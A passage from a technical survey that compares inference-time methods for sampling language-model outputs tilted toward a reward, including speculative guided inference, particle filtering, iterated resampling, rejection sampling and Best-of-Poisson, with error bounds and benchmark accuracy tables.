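Working in steps keeps the mismatch between the models manageable. Geuter and colleagues estimated χ²(P ‖ S) for single steps on 50 mathematics problems and found averages of 1.48 and 3.91 for two pairs of models, with maxima of 109 and 155. If ten independent steps each had a divergence of 1.48, the divergence for the whole answer would be about 8,800. Each estimate uses 64 drafted steps, so it can miss steps that are likely under the large model but very unlikely under the draft model.

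The guarantee covers one step without the fallback to the large model, and adding the fallback changes the limit. Let q be the target's total probability of steps whose corrected reward is below u. As n grows, the probability of each of these steps approaches q times its target probability, and the probability of every other step approaches (1 + q) times its target probability. In the two-answer example with u = 0.5, the probability of answer a approaches 0.94 instead of 0.75.

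The 1/√n guarantee mentioned earlier covers the full step, including the fallback, and states that the difference between its expected true reward and the target's goes to zero. The proof assumes that steps above the threshold are truly better on average, and that the large model's selections pass the threshold at least as often as the draft model's. But it only limits how far the expected true reward can fall below the target's. Under these assumptions, the fallback can keep the expected true reward above the target's even as n grows, as it does in the example if the reward is accurate. This objection comes from checking the algebra, not from a published correction.

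In one published trace, the correction caught a rounding error that the process reward model missed. The draft model rounded 233/43 to 5.5, and the process reward model scored the step 0.998. The corrected reward was only 0.148, because the large model assigned the step a probability about e^17, or 24 million, times lower than the draft model did. The large model then wrote 5.4186. The correction also sometimes rejects correct steps that the large model would have worded differently.

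### Accuracy and speed

Geuter and colleagues tested two pairs of models on five benchmarks, mostly mathematics and science questions. The Qwen2.5-Math models have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 models have 1.7 and 14 billion. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Each time is the reported seconds per step multiplied by the reported number of steps.

| Models | n | Soft Best-of-n, draft model | Guided inference | Soft Best-of-n, large model | Seconds per answer, guided | Seconds per answer, large model |
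|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 1 | 50.4 | 54.4 | 58.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 4 | 55.5 | 59.5 | 61.3 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 16 | 57.8 | 60.0 | 62.1 | 8.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 256 | 58.7 | 60.7 | 62.5 | 75 | 65 |
| Qwen3 | 1 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 67.5 | 8.4 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 56.6 | 65.2 | 68.9 | 15.0 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 | 16 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 69.4 | 33 | 45 |
| Qwen3 | 64 | 59.7 | 67.0 | 69.6 | 94 | 120 |

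At the same n, guided inference closes much of the gap between the two models and is up to 28% faster than selection with the large model. It also beats reward-guided speculative decoding, a 2025 method by Liao and colleagues that accepts draft steps based on their raw reward. That method averaged 60.9% on Qwen3 at n = 16.

Guided inference compares less favourably when running time is taken into account. With Qwen3, a single answer from the large model, with no selection, took 13.7 seconds and was right 67.5% of the time. Guided inference with 64 candidates was right about as often but took 94 seconds. With Qwen2.5-Math at n = 256, guided inference was slower than using the large model alone. The 7-billion-parameter reward model takes up much of the running time in every method, and Geuter and colleagues expect a smaller one to increase the savings.

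### What stepwise selection needs to be exact

As in the additive reward model, selecting after each step can keep the number of candidates needed from growing exponentially with length, because it discards poor openings early. In real text, however, the score for a partial response has to estimate the reward of the finished response.

For a partial answer h, define

v(h) = E_P[ e^(r(X)/λ) | X begins with h ]

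This is the average over continuations that exact token-by-token sampling requires. The target chooses the next step with probability

P*(next | h) = P(next | h) · v(h, next) / v(h)

Tilting each step by v therefore produces the target exactly. Tilting by the average final reward can produce a very different distribution. Suppose λ = 0.1 and a model opens with A or B equally often. A leads to a reward of 1 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise, while B always leads to 0.5. The average rewards are 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, and tilting by them gives A a probability of 1.8%. But v(A) is about 2,204 and v(B) is about 148, so the target gives A a probability of 93.7%.

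A function like v is called the optimal twist in sequential Monte Carlo, the general method behind the particle algorithms below. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the optimal twist is generally intractable, so people design an approximation by hand or train one.

### Keeping many partial answers

Stepwise Soft Best-of-n keeps one partial answer, so it cannot return to an opening that it has dropped. Particle methods keep n of them. With approximate scores v̂, each round has three operations:

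1. Extend every partial answer by one step drawn from P.
2. Give each a weight equal to its new score divided by its old one, v̂(new)/v̂(old).
3. Draw n partial answers with replacement, in proportion to the weights, and continue from these.

*Sampling for Quality* (2026) gives a more general weight for steps drawn from a distribution other than P. Repeated resampling can leave many copies of the same text, so the paper also adds Metropolis–Hastings moves, which propose changes to the partial answers.

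The product of the weights along one answer is its final score divided by its initial score, because the intermediate scores cancel. If the final score is e^(r/λ), the method converges to P* as n grows, even when the intermediate scores are wrong. If the method resamples only at the end, it is Soft Best-of-n. Accurate intermediate scores reduce the number of particles needed.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound that number. Let T be the number of steps and c the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any single step. Let D limit the chi-square divergence between the distributions of partial answers implied by v and by v̂. Then

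TV ≤ T (1 + √D) √(c/n)

For fixed c and D, the number of particles needed grows with the square of the sequence length. For example, if the symbols are independent with density ratios 1.5 and 0.5, and the scores are exact, the bound guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.1 with 1.5 million particles for 100 symbols and 150 million for 1,000. For the same guarantee, the whole-sequence bound (1 + V)/n requires 5 × 10^10 candidates for 100 symbols and 8 × 10^97 for 1,000.

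These guarantees still require far more particles than are used in practice, and part of that requirement is inherent to the method. Golowich and colleagues prove that ordinary particle filtering can need on the order of √T particles even with exact scores, because the particles compete with one another in step 3. They instead accept each proposed extension separately, with probability v̂(new)/(c v̂(old)), where c must be large enough to keep this at most 1. A single particle then gives an exact sample if the scores are exact. In the example, generating 100 symbols this way takes 150 symbol draws on average.

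*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) similarly combines particles with rejection sampling and uses extra draws at every token to estimate the normalising constants.

If the scores v̂ can be wrong by a constant factor, any particle method that prunes without using information from later steps needs at least on the order of log T/log log T particles. Golowich and colleagues leave open how much the gap between this lower bound and their upper bound can be narrowed.

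### What the particle experiments found

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, applied particle filtering to the reasoning steps of small language models, with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. All selection methods had a budget of 64 generations. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was:

| Model | One greedy answer | Best-of-n | Parallel beam search | Particle filtering |
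|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 46.6% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 58.6% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

The gain over Best-of-n was 13 to 16 percentage points for the general-purpose Llama models and 3 to 4 for the mathematics models. Puri and colleagues also report that particle filtering needs 4 to 16 times fewer generations than parallel beam search for the same accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B, 8 particles matched a beam search with a budget of 128. These budgets count generated answers but not calls to the reward model, which Best-of-n makes only once per answer and particle filtering makes at every step.

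The results provide little evidence about whether the algorithm converges to P*. As printed, it weights each partial answer by the exponential of its current score and does not divide by the previous weight. With many particles, it therefore approaches a distribution proportional to P(x) times the exponential of the sum of the scores from all steps, whereas P* uses only the final reward.

Golowich and colleagues tested how well the method approximates the target. They made one model imitate its own behaviour under a different prompt, so that they could sample the target directly and compute exact scores. With 32 particles, the sampling error was larger when the scores were less accurate and when the target was further from the reference model, as the theory predicts.

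In Golowich and colleagues' experiments on MATH500, particle filtering with n = 32 was at least as accurate as Best-of-n on the vast majority of problems. On ten problems, however, sharper scores often gave higher accuracy even though they fitted the target worse. The researchers suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also miss some correct ones. That is acceptable only if the user needs one correct answer rather than the whole distribution.

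### Carrying the selected answer forward

Iterated importance resampling improves the approximation without scoring partial answers. It can start from any answer. Each round repeats the earlier step of selecting one answer from the current answer and n − 1 new draws from P, then uses the selected answer as the current answer in the next round.

Each round leaves the target unchanged. If the current answer comes from P*, the probability that it is x and that the round replaces it with a different answer y is

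(n − 1) P(x) P(y) · E[ W(x) W(y) / (W(x) + W(y) + W_3 + … + W_n) ]

Swapping x and y does not change this expression, so the flows in the two directions balance.

By the lower bound that Laitinen and Vihola quote, each round amounts to a fresh draw from the target with probability at least (n − 1)/(2w + n − 1), where w is the largest density ratio. After k rounds, therefore,

TV ≤ ( 2w / (2w + n − 1) )^k

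The error falls geometrically in k at fixed n. If W has no upper limit, convergence is slower than geometric.

In the two-answer example with n = 2, each round halves the distance from the target. One starting draw and nine rounds use ten answers and leave a distance of 0.0005, while Soft Best-of-n with ten candidates leaves 0.020. With n = 2, a round replaces the current answer with probability W(new)/(W(new) + W(current)). The Metropolis–Hastings rule replaces the current answer more often and converges faster in this example.

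Rare answers still require many draws. When w is much larger than n, bringing the bound down to 0.01 takes about 2w log 100 new draws in total, however they are divided into rounds. For w = 22,000, this is about 200,000 draws. The choice of n mainly affects how many of them can run in parallel.

Laitinen and Vihola's 2025 paper tunes n automatically for users who need many samples from the same target. Successive answers are correlated, because a round may keep the one it has. A larger n makes this less likely but takes longer. They model the time per round as a + bn and minimise

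(a + bn) · (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the average probability of keeping the current answer. The algorithm estimates ρ and its slope from the weights it has already computed, and adjusts n slightly after every round. If the best value lies between two whole numbers, it chooses between them at random.

Averages of bounded functions provably still converge to the correct values while n changes. For language models, the benefit comes mostly from sampling many answers to one prompt, since each new prompt has its own target.

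### Accepting or rejecting each draw

If the reward has a known upper bound b, rejection sampling can draw exactly from the target distribution by accepting each candidate x with probability e^((r(x) − b)/λ). This takes e^(b/λ)/Z draws on average.

For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 at λ = 0.1, rejection sampling samples exactly from the target and takes ten draws on average, although about one run in a hundred takes more than 44. Soft Best-of-n with ten candidates is about 0.12 from the target in total variation, based on the leading term of its expansion.

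A user who can't wait indefinitely can stop after n draws and return some other candidate if none has passed. The total variation distance from the target is then at most the probability that none passes, which is 0.9^n in this case. At n = 50 this bound is 0.005, while the distance for Soft Best-of-n is about 0.025.

The method depends on a tight limit b. Setting b too high by g multiplies the average number of draws by e^(g/λ). For example, if the best available answer scores 0.8 and the user sets b to 1, the method needs 7.4 times as many draws on average at λ = 0.1. Setting b too low makes the output inexact, because all answers that score above b are then accepted with the same probability, 1.

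Particle methods can use the same idea. Golowich and colleagues run the whole particle filter repeatedly and accept its output with a probability based on the total weights. When v̂ is always within a constant factor of v, the error then falls exponentially with the number of particles.

### Randomising n in Best-of-n

Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, needs neither softmax weights nor a limit on the reward. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1 so that n is never zero, and runs Best-of-n with that n. On average, it generates μ + 1 candidates.

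Suppose that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws is below u with probability u^n, and averaging over the random n gives u e^(μ(u − 1)). The density of the returned reward is the derivative,

(μu + 1) e^(μ(u − 1))

The tilted target has a density proportional to e^(u/λ). Best-of-Poisson's density has the same exponential shape, apart from the slowly varying factor μu + 1. Khalaf and colleagues find that, at equal expected reward, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from P exceeds the target's by at most 0.007 nats. Because the expected rewards are equal, this excess is also the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson's output from the target.

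For the target at λ = 0.1, the matching μ is 8.88. Best-of-Poisson then uses 9.9 answers on average and has an excess of 0.0001 nats. Ordinary Best-of-n is already close, with an excess of 0.006 nats at n = 9. Randomising n helps more when n is small. Best-of-2 has an excess of 0.02 nats, whereas Best-of-Poisson with μ = 2 has 0.0005. Randomising n also allows any average strength of selection, since μ, unlike n, doesn't have to be a whole number. HedgeTune can tune μ the same way it tunes n.

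Best-of-Poisson's close match to the target depends on the rewards being evenly spread. Like Best-of-n, it uses only the order of the rewards, so in general it approximates a target tilted by rank. Large ties in the rewards also break the match. In the earlier comparison with three equally likely answers (rewards 0, 0.9 and 1), Best-of-Poisson has a divergence from P of 0.618 nats at the same expected reward, higher than Best-of-n's 0.555.

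### Costs, requirements and remaining error

In the table, "answers" means complete answers or partial answers with the same total number of tokens. All methods except Best-of-Poisson also need λ and the numerical rewards.

| Method | Cost of one returned answer | What else the user must know | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Best-of-n | n answers from P | Nothing | KL at most log(1 + V/n) |
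| Draft candidates with corrected reward | n draft answers and one pass of the large model over each | Probabilities under both models; the draft model must cover P | KL at most log(1 + V_S/n), where V_S can far exceed V |
| Guided speculative inference with fallback | The same, plus n steps from the large model after each rejection | Also step scores and a threshold | Does not vanish in general |
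| Particle filtering | n answers, with a score after every step | Scores that predict e^(r/λ) at the end | TV at most T(1 + √D)√(c/n) |
| One particle with stepwise rejection | About c answers | The same scores and an upper limit on their growth per step | None if the scores are exact |
| Iterated importance resampling | 1 + k(n − 1) answers for k rounds | Nothing to run it; w to bound the error | TV at most (2w/(2w + n − 1))^k |
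| Rejection sampling | e^(b/λ)/Z answers on average | An upper limit b on the reward | None |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ + 1 answers on average | Only the order of the rewards | At most 0.007 nats for evenly spread rewards; no general limit |
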